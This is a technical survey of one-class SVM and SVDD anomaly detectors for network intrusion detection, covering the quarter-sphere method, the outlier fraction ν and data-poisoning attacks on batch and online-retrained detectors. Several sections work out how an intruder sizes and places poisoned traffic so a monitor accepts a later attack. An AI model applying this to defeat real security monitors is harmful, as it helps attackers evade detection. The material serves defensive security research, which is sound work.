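Laskov and colleagues thought that the usual one-class SVM fitted the wrong shape to network data. Many features of network traffic, such as durations and normalized distances from the mean, are one-sided, meaning that they are never negative and mostly close to zero. The most ordinary connections therefore sit at the edge of the data, near the origin, whereas a sphere fitted around the data is centred somewhere in the middle.

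When a single feature follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, its most common values are those nearest zero. With ν set to 0.1 and a large sample, SVDD without a kernel accepts values from about 0.06 to 3.3, rejecting roughly 4 per cent of the points for being too high and 6 per cent for being too low. Most of the rejected points come from the densest part of the distribution. In two-dimensional tests with a Gaussian kernel, Laskov and colleagues likewise found that a smooth boundary excluded some points near the origin, while a more flexible one became ragged and detected no anomalies.

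Their solution was to fix the centre of the sphere at the origin. In two dimensions, data with no negative values occupies only a quarter of such a sphere, hence the name quarter-sphere. With the centre fixed, the dual problem is to

minimize −Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, xᵢ)

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νℓ) for every i, and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

Without the double sum over pairs of points, the quadratic program becomes a linear one, and training takes much less computation. Sorting the points by k(xᵢ, xᵢ) is enough to solve it. This term is the squared distance of point i from the centre, so the best solution gives as much weight as possible to the farthest points. With 1,000 connections and ν = 0.02, the 20 farthest get a weight of 0.05 each and the rest get none. The radius lies between the distances of the 20th and 21st farthest points. Apart from ties and rounding, the detector rejects exactly a fraction ν of the training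 points, whereas the ordinary one-class SVM guarantees only that this fraction is at most ν.

The Gaussian kernel needs an extra step because it places every point at the same distance from the origin. Laskov and colleagues therefore moved the origin of the feature space to the mean of the training points. The squared distance of a connection x from this new centre is

k(x, x) − (2/ℓ) Σⱼ k(x, xⱼ) + (1/ℓ²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

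Under the Gaussian kernel, the first term is always 1 and the last is the same for every connection. Only the middle term affects the ranking, and it depends on the connection's average similarity to the whole recording. As ν nears 1, an ordinary one-class SVM approaches the same score. Each attack in the recording counts as much in the average as a normal connection.

The distance formula contains neither ν nor the dual weights. Changing ν resizes the sphere around a fixed centre, which changes how many connections the monitor flags but not the ranking of connections by how anomalous they are.

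In their first experiment, on KDD data with 2 per cent attacks, Laskov and colleagues compared the quarter-sphere with the ordinary detectors at two kernel widths. They averaged ten runs and considered only false alarm rates up to 10 per cent, since higher rates are unacceptable in practice. The quarter-sphere did better at both widths. Its advantage was larger at σ = 1 but still clear at σ = 12 when false alarm rates were low. Laskov and colleagues suspected that Eskin and colleagues had chosen their kernel setting through careful experimentation, which is difficult without labeled attacks.

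### Three ways of setting ν

Laskov and colleagues then examined the case where attacks are not rare. A flood attack consists of many connections, so attacks could easily make up more than 1 per cent of an unchecked recording. The researchers varied the attack ratio and ν in three ways and tested the sphere (ordinary SVDD) and the quarter-sphere in each case.

| Attack ratio | ν | Result |
|---|---|---|
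| 1% to 20% | Equal to the attack ratio | Both detectors get worse as attacks become more common |
| 1% to 20% | 0.05 | Both get worse by about as much |
| 5% | 0.01 to 0.20 | The sphere does best at higher values; the quarter-sphere does not change |

The most important result is in the top row, where the detectors' accuracy fell noticeably as the share of attacks rose, even though ν was set to that exact share. Laskov and colleagues had expected this setting to compensate for the contamination and keep the detectors accurate. Accuracy fell about as much as when they left ν at 0.05 throughout, so knowing the true contamination fraction brought no visible benefit.

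Only the sphere results provide evidence for this. Since ν does not affect how the quarter-sphere ranks connections, that detector must give the same ROC curve on the same data whether ν is matched to the attack ratio or fixed at 0.05. For the sphere, ν affects the dual weights and therefore the position of the centre, so matching it to the attack ratio could have helped.

The third scenario is also evidence against matching ν to the attack ratio. The true ratio was 5 per cent, but the sphere did best with ν at the higher end of the range. A higher ν evens out the dual weights, which moves the centre towards the mean of all the data, which the centred quarter-sphere uses from the start. The sphere may therefore have improved because its centre depended less on a few extreme points.

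Laskov and colleagues concluded that a fixed ν is a reasonable strategy, at least with the normalization they used. This holds for the ranking, which is what a ROC curve measures. The choice of ν would still matter to a company that uses the fitted boundary without adjusting its threshold, because setting ν to 0.20 instead of 0.01 could produce up to twenty times as many rejections in the training data.

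### How attacks shift the normalization

Laskov and colleagues blame the fall in accuracy on the normalization of the features. Each feature measures a connection's distance from the mean, and the mean includes the attacks. As attacks become more common, the mean moves closer to them and they look less unusual.

Suppose that a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal connections, and a value of 10 in every attack. With 1 per cent attacks, the overall mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 1.4, so an attack is 7 standard deviations from the mean and a typical normal connection is 0.07 away. With 20 per cent attacks, the mean rises to 2 and the standard deviation to 4.1, so an attack is 2 standard deviations away and a typical normal connection is 0.5 away. If half the connections were attacks, the mean would be 5, and attacks and typical normal connections would be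 equally far from it.

This example assumes a one-sided feature, which records the size of a deviation but not its direction. If the feature also recorded direction, a change in the mean would shift every connection by the same amount and leave the distances between them unchanged, so only the increase in the standard deviation would affect the sphere.

The explanation is plausible, and it would account for the detector's failure even with a correct ν. Normalization happens before the detector is fitted, and ν affects only the fitting. If the normalized features already place attacks close to normal traffic, no choice of ν can separate them.

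But the experiments cannot show that normalization was the main cause, because adding attacks has two other effects, either of which could reduce accuracy even if the normalization stayed the same. It gives each attack more similar neighbours, which undermines the assumption that attacks lie in sparse regions. It also changes the detector's centre, which is determined from data that includes the attacks.

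Laskov and colleagues could have tested their explanation by using the KDD labels to calculate the means and standard deviations from normal connections alone, then keeping those values fixed while raising the attack ratio. If accuracy had then held steady, normalization would have been the cause, and a company could have looked for averages that a minority of attacks cannot shift so easily. If accuracy had still fallen, the cause would have been the detector or the number of attacks. They left the question to future work and recommended paying particular attention to normalization. The result would have applied first to simulated traffic with an attack ratio that the experimenters chose.

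## What the outlier fraction limits, and how a poisoner can use it

The detector itself would still be vulnerable even if the engineers found a normalization that attacks can't distort and knew the contamination fraction exactly. The ν-property limits how many training points the detector rejects, but the rejected points stay in the fit and carry the maximum dual weight. An intruder who knows ν can work out from this how many connections to send.

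### The mean of the worst cases

Fix the centre a of an SVDD sphere and let dᵢ be the squared distance of training point i from it. As Chang and colleagues note, the slack of point i is then dᵢ − R² if the point is outside the sphere and zero otherwise. With C = 1/(νℓ), the objective becomes

R² + (1/(νℓ)) Σᵢ max(dᵢ − R², 0).

Suppose the budget νℓ is a whole number m. The best radius leaves the m farthest points outside or on the sphere, so the slacks add up to the sum of the m largest squared distances minus mR². Dividing by m and adding R² cancels the radius and leaves the mean of the m largest squared distances. If νℓ is not a whole number, the next farthest point gets partial weight.

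SVDD therefore looks for the centre that minimizes the mean of the largest ν fraction of squared distances. Applying the same step to the one-class SVM, with the threshold ρ in place of the radius, turns its objective into ½‖w‖² minus the mean of the lowest ν fraction of scores. With 1,000 connections and ν = 0.02, this mean covers only the 20 most unusual connections. The other 980 affect the result only if changing the boundary would make one of them more unusual than some of those 20.

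Banks use the same quantity to measure risk. The value-at-risk of a portfolio is a high percentile of its possible losses, and the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean of the losses beyond that percentile. Gotoh and Takeda (2004), in *A Linear Classification Model Based on Conditional Geometric Score*, built a two-class classifier on CVaR and proved it equivalent to a ν-support vector machine under some settings. Takeda and Sugiyama (2008), in *ν-Support Vector Machine as Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimization*, proved that an extended two-class ν-support vector machine, which allows every ν between 0 and 1, minimizes the mean error over the worst ν fraction of training examples. *Novelty detection on path space* (2025) gives the derivation for the one-class SVM and credits the result to a 2014 paper by Tsyurmasto and colleagues.

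Takeda and Sugiyama present the worst-case mean as an improvement on the hard boundary, which depends on the single worst example, and describe it as less sensitive to an outlier. It is less sensitive, because averaging over 20 points dilutes the worst one, but that point still contributes to the average.

CVaR suits a bank because the bank's largest losses are real and it wants to avoid them. But in an unchecked recording, the most extreme points are the most likely to be errors or attacks. A detector that minimizes the mean distance from its centre to those points moves the centre towards them.

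### Ninety-nine points on a line

For example, suppose SVDD with a single feature and no kernel is trained on 99 normal points evenly spaced from −1 to 1, with ν = 0.095, which gives a budget of 9.4 points. The fitted detector accepts values from −0.92 to 0.92 and rejects four points at each end. Those eight points have the maximum weight, and the two points on the boundary share the remaining weight. The other 89 have no weight, so they could all move to 0.5 without changing the accepted interval.

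Now a faulty sensor adds one reading of 100. The budget rises to 9.5 points, and the detector rejects the new reading, but it now accepts everything from −0.84 to 20.2, including values such as 5, 10 and 20 that resemble nothing in the training data. The centre is the weighted average of the points' positions, and the reading of 100 has a weight of 1/9.5, or about 0.105, so it adds 10.5 to the centre. The rest of the weight is on the leftmost normal points, which lower the centre only to 9.7.

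Moving the centre from 0 to 9.7 lowers the worst-case mean, which is the mean of the largest squared distances, from about 1,053 to about 959. With the centre at 0, almost all of that mean comes from the faulty reading, whose squared distance is nearly 10,000. The move brings the centre closer to that reading, which lowers the mean even though every normal point is now much farther from the centre.

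A hard boundary would have done worse, accepting everything up to 100, but the soft boundary reduces the damage only by a constant factor. Its upper limit is about 0.21 times the position of the faulty reading, so a reading of 1,000 raises the limit to about 210, and more extreme readings raise it further without bound. The resistance proposition does not apply here because it covers only the one-class SVM's hyperplane and movements along w.

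Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study the same weakness for CVaR in general. They assume heavy-tailed losses, meaning that very large values are rare but not negligible. They show that a single observation can make the fitted model switch to a different choice even when one is clearly best for the whole distribution. The probability of this falls as the sample grows, but only at a polynomial rate. Their bounds on the fitted model's excess risk are also inversely proportional to the tail fraction, which corresponds to ν.

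These results apply most directly to detectors that use raw features such as bytes sent, where one transfer can be thousands of times larger than another. A Gaussian kernel removes this heavy tail because it limits how far any point can be from the centre in feature space.

### How much weight poison can hold

Let poison make up a fraction ε of the training set. There are then εℓ poisoned points, and none has a weight above 1/(νℓ), so their combined weight is at most

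εℓ × 1/(νℓ) = ε/ν.

Under the Gaussian kernel no similarity exceeds 1, so the poison can directly add at most ε/ν to the score of any connection, wherever the intruder places the points. With ν = 0.10 and one per cent poison, that is at most 0.1. The poison also has an indirect effect. The weights sum to 1, so any weight on the poisoned points is taken from the normal connections. This lowers the normal connections' scores, and usually the threshold as well.

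The guarantee still allows a small amount of poison to have a large share of the weight. If one per cent of the training points are poisoned, they have one per cent of the weight in a plain average, but they can have ten per cent in a one-class SVM with ν = 0.10 and half with ν = 0.02. An engineer who lowers ν because the data seems fairly clean therefore makes the model more vulnerable to any poison it does contain.

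If the detector rejects all the poison, the poison's combined weight is exactly ε/ν. The poison therefore has all the weight when ν equals the contamination fraction, the lowest value that Tax and Duin's rule permits. Suppose 1,000 connections include 20 attacks, the engineers set ν to 0.02, and the detector rejects exactly those 20. Each attack then has a weight of 0.05, and the score of a new connection would be its average similarity to the 20 attacks.

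For a detector like this to work, normal connections would have to resemble the attacks more than the attacks resemble one another, even counting each attack's similarity of 1 to itself. This is possible if the attacks surround the normal traffic, since a point in the middle may be closer to all of them than they are to each other, but not if the attacks are near-copies of a single type. Matching ν to ε can therefore produce the ideal outcome only for some arrangements of the contamination, and an intruder can avoid those.

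### When a cluster passes as normal

The worst case for the engineers is a tight group of near-identical attacks far from everything else. With a Gaussian kernel, a simple formula gives the point at which the detector starts to accept such a group.

Suppose the similarity between any two attacks in the group is 1, and the similarity between an attack and a normal connection is 0. Each attack then has a score of p, the group's combined weight, because only attacks in the group contribute to it. Let s be the threshold the detector would have if it trained on the normal connections alone. In the contaminated fit, these connections hold only 1 − p of the weight, so a connection on their boundary scores (1 − p)s.

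The detector rejects the attacks if they score below that boundary even with their maximum weight of ε/ν. It accepts them once p ≥ (1 − p)s, or p ≥ s/(1 + s). Substituting ε/ν for p gives the cluster threshold:

ε ≥ νs/(1 + s).

Since s is an average of similarities, it is at most 1, and s/(1 + s) is at most one half. The detector therefore accepts a tight, distant group by the time it makes up half of ν, and often much earlier. (Strictly, s belongs to a clean fit with a slightly smaller outlier fraction, (ν − ε)/(1 − ε), because the rejected attacks use up part of the budget.)

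Suppose the company's normal traffic consists of four equally common kinds: web browsing, email, file transfers and database queries. Connections are nearly identical within each kind and have almost no similarity across kinds. Each normal connection then resembles a quarter of the clean data, so s is 0.25. With ν = 0.10, the cluster threshold is 0.10 × 0.25/1.25, or two per cent.

In a recording of 1,000 connections, that is 20 identical probes. Each can have a weight of 0.01, which gives the probes a combined weight and a score of 0.2. The four kinds of normal traffic share the remaining 0.8, so they also score 0.2 each, and the detector in effect treats the probes as a fifth kind. If there were only 19 probes, they would score 0.19 and normal connections about 0.2025, and the detector would reject every probe.

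The detector accepts 20 identical probes, even though it has rejected fewer than half of the 100 outliers it is allowed. The ν-property alone would guarantee acceptance only if there were more than 100 identical probes.

If 20 attacks had nothing in common, the detector would reject them all. Each would be similar only to itself and would score 0.01, far below the threshold of 0.2, although together they would still hold a fifth of the weight. The outlier fraction therefore handles isolated errors much better than repeated ones, and an intruder can repeat a connection with almost no effort.

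The table gives the cluster threshold for several values of ν and s.

| Boundary score of clean data (s) | ν = 0.02 | ν = 0.10 | ν = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 3.3% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 4.5% |

Low values of s are common where normal behaviour is varied or the kernel is narrow. In toy experiments at ν = 0.1, Schölkopf and colleagues reported a margin of 0.62, which allows a rough check. The weighted mean of the support vectors' scores equals ‖w‖², and no support vector scores above ρ, so ‖w‖² is at most ρ. Since the margin is ρ/‖w‖, ρ is at most the square of the margin, so the boundary score was at most 0.38. A tight, distant group added to such data would need to make up about 2.8 per cent of the training set, or less, to pass.

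The formula is also relevant to the 2004 tests, in which matching ν to the attack ratio brought no visible benefit. When ν equals ε, the ratio ε/ν is 1, well above one half, the most the formula requires for a tight, distant group. Flood attacks consist of many similar connections, so this could have contributed to the falling accuracy that Laskov and colleagues attributed to normalization. The formula would apply only roughly, since the attacks in the KDD data were neither perfectly tight nor perfectly distant.

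### Poison just inside the boundary

Placing poison just inside the boundary does not expand the accepted region. An intruder who knows that the detector rejects a fixed share of its training points might still try it, because the detector would keep the poison and reject normal points instead.

In the example with 99 points, the clean boundary is at 0.92. Suppose the intruder adds 20 points at 0.9, just inside it. The training set grows to 119 points and the budget to 11.3, so the detector rejects ten normal points instead of eight. Although poison makes up 17 per cent of the data, the intruder gains nothing, because the accepted interval shrinks to between −0.90 and 0.90.

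Points strictly inside the boundary have zero weight, so their positions do not affect the centre or the radius. These points matter only because adding them increases ℓ, which raises the number of points the detector can reject. Twenty points at 0.5 would give the same interval to two decimal places. The points at 0.9 have a small weight only because the boundary has moved inward until it touches them.

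This could still help an intruder who wants to cause false alarms. Adding 99 copies of an ordinary value, 0, doubles the training set and the budget. The detector then rejects 18 of the original 99 points, and the accepted interval shrinks to between −0.82 and 0.82. If the security staff give up on a monitor that flags so much normal traffic, the intruder may still have succeeded.

To make the detector accept something new, the intruder needs poison points that lie outside the clean boundary but inside or on the refitted one. Six points at 1.5 are enough, though they make up less than six per cent of the 105 training points, well below ν. The detector could have rejected all six without exceeding its limit of just under ten. Instead, it accepts everything from −0.92 to 1.5 and rejects four normal points at the left end.

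The detector cannot reject the six points, because each would then have its full weight, for a total of 0.60, and that would pull the centre so far to the right that the points would no longer be outside. At the solution, a combined weight of only 0.51 on these points is enough to hold the boundary at 1.5. The normal points at the left end have the remaining weight, and some of them are now too far from the centre to be accepted.

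| Points added to the 99 | Accepted interval | Are the added points accepted? | Normal points rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.92 to 0.92 | | 8 |
| 20 at 0.9 | −0.90 to 0.90 | Yes | 10 |
| 5 at 1.5 | −0.92 to 1.49 | No | 4 |
| 6 at 1.5 | −0.92 to 1.50 | Yes | 4 |
| 1 at 11 | −0.84 to 1.50 | No | 8 |
| 1 at 100 | −0.84 to 20.2 | No | 8 |

With five points at 1.5, the detector narrowly rejects them, but the intruder still gets almost the whole extension. Without a kernel, a single point at 11 is enough to move the upper limit to 1.50. The detector rejects that point, so an engineer who looks through the rejected points might notice it and remove it. After the attack with six points, the same engineer would find only normal points among those rejected, because the detector has accepted all six poisoned ones.

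### What the intruder needs to know

In a batch attack of this kind, the intruder picks the behaviour they want the monitor to accept later, works out how many copies would exceed the cluster threshold, and sends that many before training. The calculation requires the outlier fraction ν, the kernel and its width, the training set size, and enough knowledge of normal traffic to estimate s.

The intruder doesn't need to know all of this. Under the Gaussian kernel, a share of ν/2 is enough for any tight, distant group, whatever the value of s. If the company has 1,000 clean connections and ν is 0.10, an intruder who knows that s is 0.25 needs 21 copies, while one who knows nothing about s needs 53. If the intruder overestimates ν, the attack still works but takes more traffic. A company that publishes its settings, or keeps a library's default, saves the intruder some guesswork.

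The size of the training set matters more in practice, because the number of copies grows with it. If the monitor trains on a million clean connections, 53 copies become about 53,000. That many copies could be noticed by other means, though a flood attack or an automated scan can easily produce them.

With a Gaussian kernel, an intruder who sends one point too few can have every point rejected. In the example with four kinds of traffic, a batch of 20 probes passes but a batch of 19 does not, and the 19 rejected probes would be easy to recognize in a list of outliers. Without a kernel, sending one point too few sets the intruder back only a little, as the example with five points at 1.5 showed.

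Identical copies end up exactly on the boundary, so a later attack that differs slightly from them has a slightly lower score, and the monitor flags it. The intruder can avoid this by scattering the poison closely around the intended attack. The intended attack is then more similar to the scattered points, on average, than they are to one another, so its score is above the threshold and it can vary slightly without being flagged.

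These calculations assume that the intruder can place points freely in the feature space. Real connections have to follow network protocols, and a connection with the desired byte counts and failed logins may be hard to construct. The calculations also assume that the poisoned points cannot shift the normalization.

### The price of a larger ν

Rearranging the cluster threshold gives the value of ν that the engineers need to exclude a tight, distant group:

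ν > ε(1 + s)/s.

The ν needed to keep out a cluster is always more than twice the contamination fraction. At s = 0.25 it is more than five times that fraction, so it takes a ν above 0.10 to keep out a two per cent cluster and above 0.25 to keep out a five per cent one. Tax and Duin's rule requires only a ν large enough to reject the expected outliers, which is far too small to keep out such clusters.

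A higher ν also lets the detector reject more normal points. With ν = 0.25 and five per cent poison, up to 20 per cent of the training set can be normal connections outside the boundary. If the share reaches 20 per cent, the monitor will raise a false alarm on roughly one in five normal connections.

Part of the difficulty is that ν both limits the weight of each point and sets the threshold. The engineers could separate these effects by fitting the detector with a high ν and then lowering the threshold. In the example with four kinds of traffic and 20 probes, ν = 0.10 gives the probes and the normal connections the same score of 0.2, so no threshold can separate them. With ν = 0.50, the probes can have a combined weight of at most 0.04. They score 0.04 and the normal connections score 0.24, so any threshold between those scores excludes the probes and accepts all the normal traffic.

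The engineers still have to decide where to put the new threshold, and the contaminated recording is a poor guide. *Novelty detection on path space* includes an experiment that avoids this problem by using clean data both to train the model and to set the threshold. The task was to detect chemical modifications in RNA molecules from the electrical signal they produce in a sequencing device. For each site on the molecule, the experiment trained a one-class SVM on 3,000 readings from an unmodified sample, then used another 100,000 unmodified readings to determine how unusual a score had to be to count as a detection. A laboratory can make an unmodified sample, but a company with an equally reliable supply of clean traffic would have had little reason to rely on ν.

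### Dense poison and the density-level view

More data doesn't solve the problem either. One way to see this is to ask what a detector would learn from an unlimited recording.

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, assume that anomalies "are not concentrated". They define concentration by comparing the distribution of the data with a reference distribution that the user chooses, such as one that spreads points evenly over the feature space. The density at a point measures how common the data is there relative to the reference. A point is normal if its density is above a chosen level and anomalous otherwise.

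Their detector learns this region by training an ordinary two-class support vector machine to separate the recorded data from artificial points drawn from the reference distribution. They proved that with a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, and suitable regularization, the learned region converges to the true dense region as the sample grows. The proof does not cover the one-class SVM of Schölkopf and colleagues.

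When the data is contaminated, the true dense region is that of the distribution that produced the whole recording, including the attacks. Suppose normal traffic makes up 98 per cent of the data and spreads evenly over half of the feature space, so its density is 0.98/0.5, or about 2. The other two per cent is poison packed into a thousandth of the space, so its density is 0.02/0.001, or 20. Any density threshold low enough to accept the normal traffic also accepts the poison. A detector that converges on the dense region will therefore include the poison more reliably as the recording gets longer, provided that the poison keeps its share of the data.

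The same issue affects the choice of ν. Steinwart and colleagues offer a way to compare detectors without labeled attacks, which the engineers would badly need for tuning. It combines two quantities: the alarm rate on held-out data, and the volume of the accepted region, which they measure by the share of artificial reference points that fall inside it. For a density level t, the combined error is

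(alarm rate + t × volume)/(1 + t).

They used it to set ν and the kernel width automatically in a test on network traffic. The data were 11,664 hourly records, each with 12 features, collected from one computer over 16 months. Their own detector and a mixture of Gaussian distributions had much lower errors than the one-class SVM at nearly all density levels. They caution that the comparison may be unfair to the one-class SVM, which does not use a reference distribution. The test included no known attacks, so it measured only how well each method found dense regions.

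On a contaminated recording, this error measure is lower for a boundary that encloses the poison. At t = 1, enclosing the dense poison from the example above lowers the alarm rate by 0.02 and raises the volume by only 0.001, so the combined error falls by almost 0.01. An engineer who tunes ν with this measure will prefer settings that put the poison inside the boundary.

Steinwart and colleagues also describe how one would separate attacks from normal traffic as well as possible in an unlabeled recording. The user would take the distribution of attacks as the reference and set the density level to 2ε, twice the contamination fraction. The traffic's density relative to the reference is above that level exactly where normal connections are more common than attacks. Dense poison would then not be a problem, because the reference distribution would be just as dense there.

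Unlike in the one-class SVM, the contamination fraction has a precise and useful role in this solution. But the user also needs the distribution of attacks, and can't determine either from an unlabeled recording. Steinwart and colleagues say the user has to guess both from prior knowledge of the problem. A reasonable guess may be possible if the contamination is accidental, as with a known type of sensor fault. But an intruder who poisons the data chooses the distribution and can change it after the engineers have made their guess.

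## Poisoning detectors that are retrained on incoming data (from 2006)

Network traffic changes with the time of day and with the programs a company runs, so a detector trained on one week of connections goes out of date. Many detectors therefore keep retraining on new traffic. As a precaution, such a detector can be set to add a connection to its training data only if it classifies that connection as normal.

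This rule blocks the batch attack, because the detector throws away anything far outside the boundary. But an intruder can send a connection at the edge of the accepted region, wait for the detector to retrain, and send another at the new edge. Each step moves the region a little, until it includes the behaviour the intruder wants to hide.

### A sphere centred on the mean

Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph analysed this attack in 2006 for a simple detector that centres a sphere of fixed radius on the mean of the training points and flags anything outside it.

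Let c be the centre, r the radius and n the number of training points. The centre is the mean of the training points, so adding a point x moves it to c + (x − c)/(n + 1). The farther x is from the centre, the more the centre moves, but the detector rejects any point more than r away. The intruder therefore does best by adding a point exactly r from the centre, in the direction of the target behaviour, which moves the centre by r/(n + 1).

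The second such point moves it by only r/(n + 2), because the mean now includes one more point. After m points, the shift in radii is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + m) ≤ ln(1 + m/n).

Solving for m shows that a shift of D radii takes at least n(e^D − 1) points. With 1,000 connections in the training data, the intruder needs about 1,720 points to move the centre by one radius and about 19,100 to move it by three.

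The intruder also has to wait for the detector to retrain between points. If the detector retrained only once, after all 1,720 points had arrived, the points would all lie at the edge of the original sphere and the centre would move by 0.63 radii. No single batch, however large, can move the centre by a full radius.

The number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with distance, but this protects the detector only against distant targets, because e^D − 1 is almost equal to D when D is small. A target 0.18 radii outside the sphere takes about 197 points, only slightly more than the 180 it would take if every point moved the centre by a full r/1,000.

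### Discarding old points

A detector that never discards old data adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes, which defeats the purpose of retraining. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) therefore studies detectors that keep a fixed number of points and discard one whenever they add another. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) is the longer journal version.

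They assume that the detector starts from clean data. They also assume that the intruder knows the algorithm and the training data, and can add points but not alter existing ones. An intruder could plausibly know the training data, since someone who can observe traffic on its way to the server sees roughly the data the detector receives.

The journal version covers four rules for choosing what to discard:

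- **Average-out** subtracts a point located at the current mean, so the detector needs to store only the mean.
- **Random-out** removes a point at random.
- **Oldest-out** removes the point that has been there longest.
- **Nearest-out** removes the existing point closest to the new one.

Under average-out, every attack point moves the centre by r/n, because the number of points stays at n. After m attack points the centre has moved m/n radii, so the number of attack points needed grows only in proportion to the distance. Random-out gives the same result on average, because the mean position of the removed point is the centre.

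Kloft and Laskov treat oldest-out as similar to average-out, but it is worse for the company. It discards normal connections first. The centre is moving away from these points, so removing them pushes it further forward. Once the intruder's points fill the memory, each lies one radius ahead of where the centre was when the point arrived. With 1,000 points in memory, the average point arrived about 500 steps ago. The centre is the mean of these points, so it advances one radius every 500 steps, twice as fast as under average-out.

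The table gives the approximate number of attack points needed against a detector that starts with 1,000 normal connections, if the intruder sends all the new traffic. The last column assumes that the normal connections leave the memory in an order unrelated to their position.

| Shift in radii | Nothing discarded | Average-out | Oldest-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 166 |
| 1 | 1,720 | 1,000 | 690 |
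| 2 | 6,390 | 2,000 | 1,160 |
| 3 | 19,100 | 3,000 | 1,670 |

The intruder can get around nearest-out by choosing each attack point according to which existing point it will push out. Standard software can find the best choice at each step by solving an optimization problem. Without this planning, nearest-out looks safer, because a new attack point would tend to replace the previous one, its nearest neighbour, and leave the normal connections in place.

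Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack on 100 points from a Gaussian distribution, with between 2 and 100 features. The shift again grew in proportion to the number of attack points, and grew faster with more features. Nearest-out resisted the attack about as well as a detector that discards nothing when there were only a few features, but it did worse than average-out when there were many.

### An intruder with a share of the traffic

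The analysis so far assumes that the intruder sends all the new traffic. A real monitor also receives normal connections, which pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov calculated how the intruder's traffic and normal traffic balance under the average-out rule.

Their notation is easy to misread. In their papers, ν is the intruder's share of incoming traffic (ε here), η is the outlier fraction of SVDD, and α is a false alarm rate, not a dual weight.

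Suppose the centre has already moved D radii. An attack point moves it forward by 1/n radii. Normal connections are still spread around the original centre, so each one moves it back by D/n radii on average. The two effects cancel when ε = (1 − ε)D, so the average shift can never exceed

ε/(1 − ε).

An intruder who sends 5 per cent of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii on average, however long they continue. With 20 per cent the limit is 0.25 radii, and with half the traffic it is one radius. To reach a target D radii outside the sphere, the intruder must send at least D/(1 + D) of the traffic.

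Kloft and Laskov call this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential one for a detector that keeps all its old points. The comparison is a little unfair, because the exponential result assumes the intruder controls all the traffic. Against an intruder with a limited share, a detector that keeps all its old points has the same limit and approaches it more slowly. The protection comes from the normal traffic and does not depend on discarding old points.

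The attack takes less time the further the intruder's share of the traffic exceeds the minimum, which is 15.3 per cent for a target 0.18 radii outside the sphere. If the detector holds 1,000 points in memory, an intruder who sends 16 per cent of the traffic succeeds after about 3,450 connections have passed through the detector, about 550 of them the intruder's. An intruder who sends half the traffic succeeds after about 400 connections, 200 of them the intruder's.

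The limit applies to the centre's average shift, and its position fluctuates around that average. Kloft and Laskov show that the fluctuations become small as the memory grows. When they simulated a 5 per cent attack on a detector with a memory of 100,000 points, the centre followed the predicted path closely.

### Resetting after false alarms

The balance above depends on the detector training on every normal connection, even those now outside the moved sphere. A detector that trains only on connections it accepts would leave these out. They lie on the side the sphere is moving away from, so they would have pulled the centre back most strongly. Once enough of them are excluded, the sphere can move much faster.

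But these rejections are also false alarms, and a company might notice them. Kloft and Laskov propose monitoring the false alarm rate and restoring a saved, safe version of the detector if the rate exceeds a limit f. Under this rule, the average shift is at most

(ε + f(1 − ε))/((1 − ε)(1 − f)).

This limit is the same as the earlier one, except that it counts rejected normal connections as the intruder's. If the intruder sends 5 per cent of the traffic and the false alarm limit is 0.5 per cent, the limit on the shift is 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 if the detector trained on all normal connections. The reset therefore keeps the shift close to the ideal limit.

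The proof assumes that normal traffic is spread symmetrically around the original centre along the direction of the attack. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge that this assumption can fail with a Gaussian kernel but say their bounds were accurate in practice. Their attack experiments used a plain dot product on normalized features, so the experiments did not directly test the Gaussian kernel.

A company would also need staff time to identify which alarms are false. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, note that even accurate anomaly detectors often have high false alarm rates, because unusual traffic is not always hostile. Legitimate changes in traffic also cause false alarms. If alarms rise because the company has installed a new program, the reset restores a detector that was not trained on the program's traffic,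 although retraining was meant to handle such changes.

Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new training data until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate reliably. Holding it for 24 hours, for example, delays the detector's adaptation by a day.

### Attacks on a web server's traffic

To test these limits, Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 requests to a web server at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST in Germany over ten days and drew 2,950 of them at random as normal data. The attacks were 69 examples of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to try out known exploits.

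The features recorded which three-byte sequences occurred in each request. There are 256³ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences, but 250 directions in the feature space accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in normal requests. The researchers set the radius so that the detector rejected 0.1 per cent of normal requests.

Kloft and Laskov first gave the intruder full control of the new data and used the nearest-out rule with 250 training points. All 20 exploits eventually got through. The intruder had to replace 2 to 35 per cent of the training points, or 5 to 88 requests. The centre moved about half as fast as the theory predicts for average-out. Kloft and Laskov attribute this to the approximations needed to turn an ideal attack point into an actual request.

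The attacks needed so few points because the exploits initially lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the sphere. At such distances, the choice of discarding rule makes little difference, and even a detector that discarded no points would have come to accept the exploits almost as quickly.

Kloft and Laskov used the distances and 1,000 training requests to calculate the minimum share of the traffic an intruder would need for each exploit. This share ranged from 5.5 to 15.2 per cent, and 15 of the 20 exploits needed more than 13 per cent. Kloft and Laskov then simulated attacks with the nearest and the farthest exploit.

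| Exploit | Distance outside the sphere, in radii | Predicted minimum share | Share that failed | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The predictions were accurate in both cases, although chance can affect the outcome when the memory is small. With 1,000 points and a 14 per cent share, the average shift stops about 0.016 radii short of the WebDAV exploit, while the theoretical bound on fluctuations allows a standard deviation of up to 0.026 radii. The actual fluctuations may well have been smaller, since the bound allows for normal data that vary as widely as possible in the direction of the attack.

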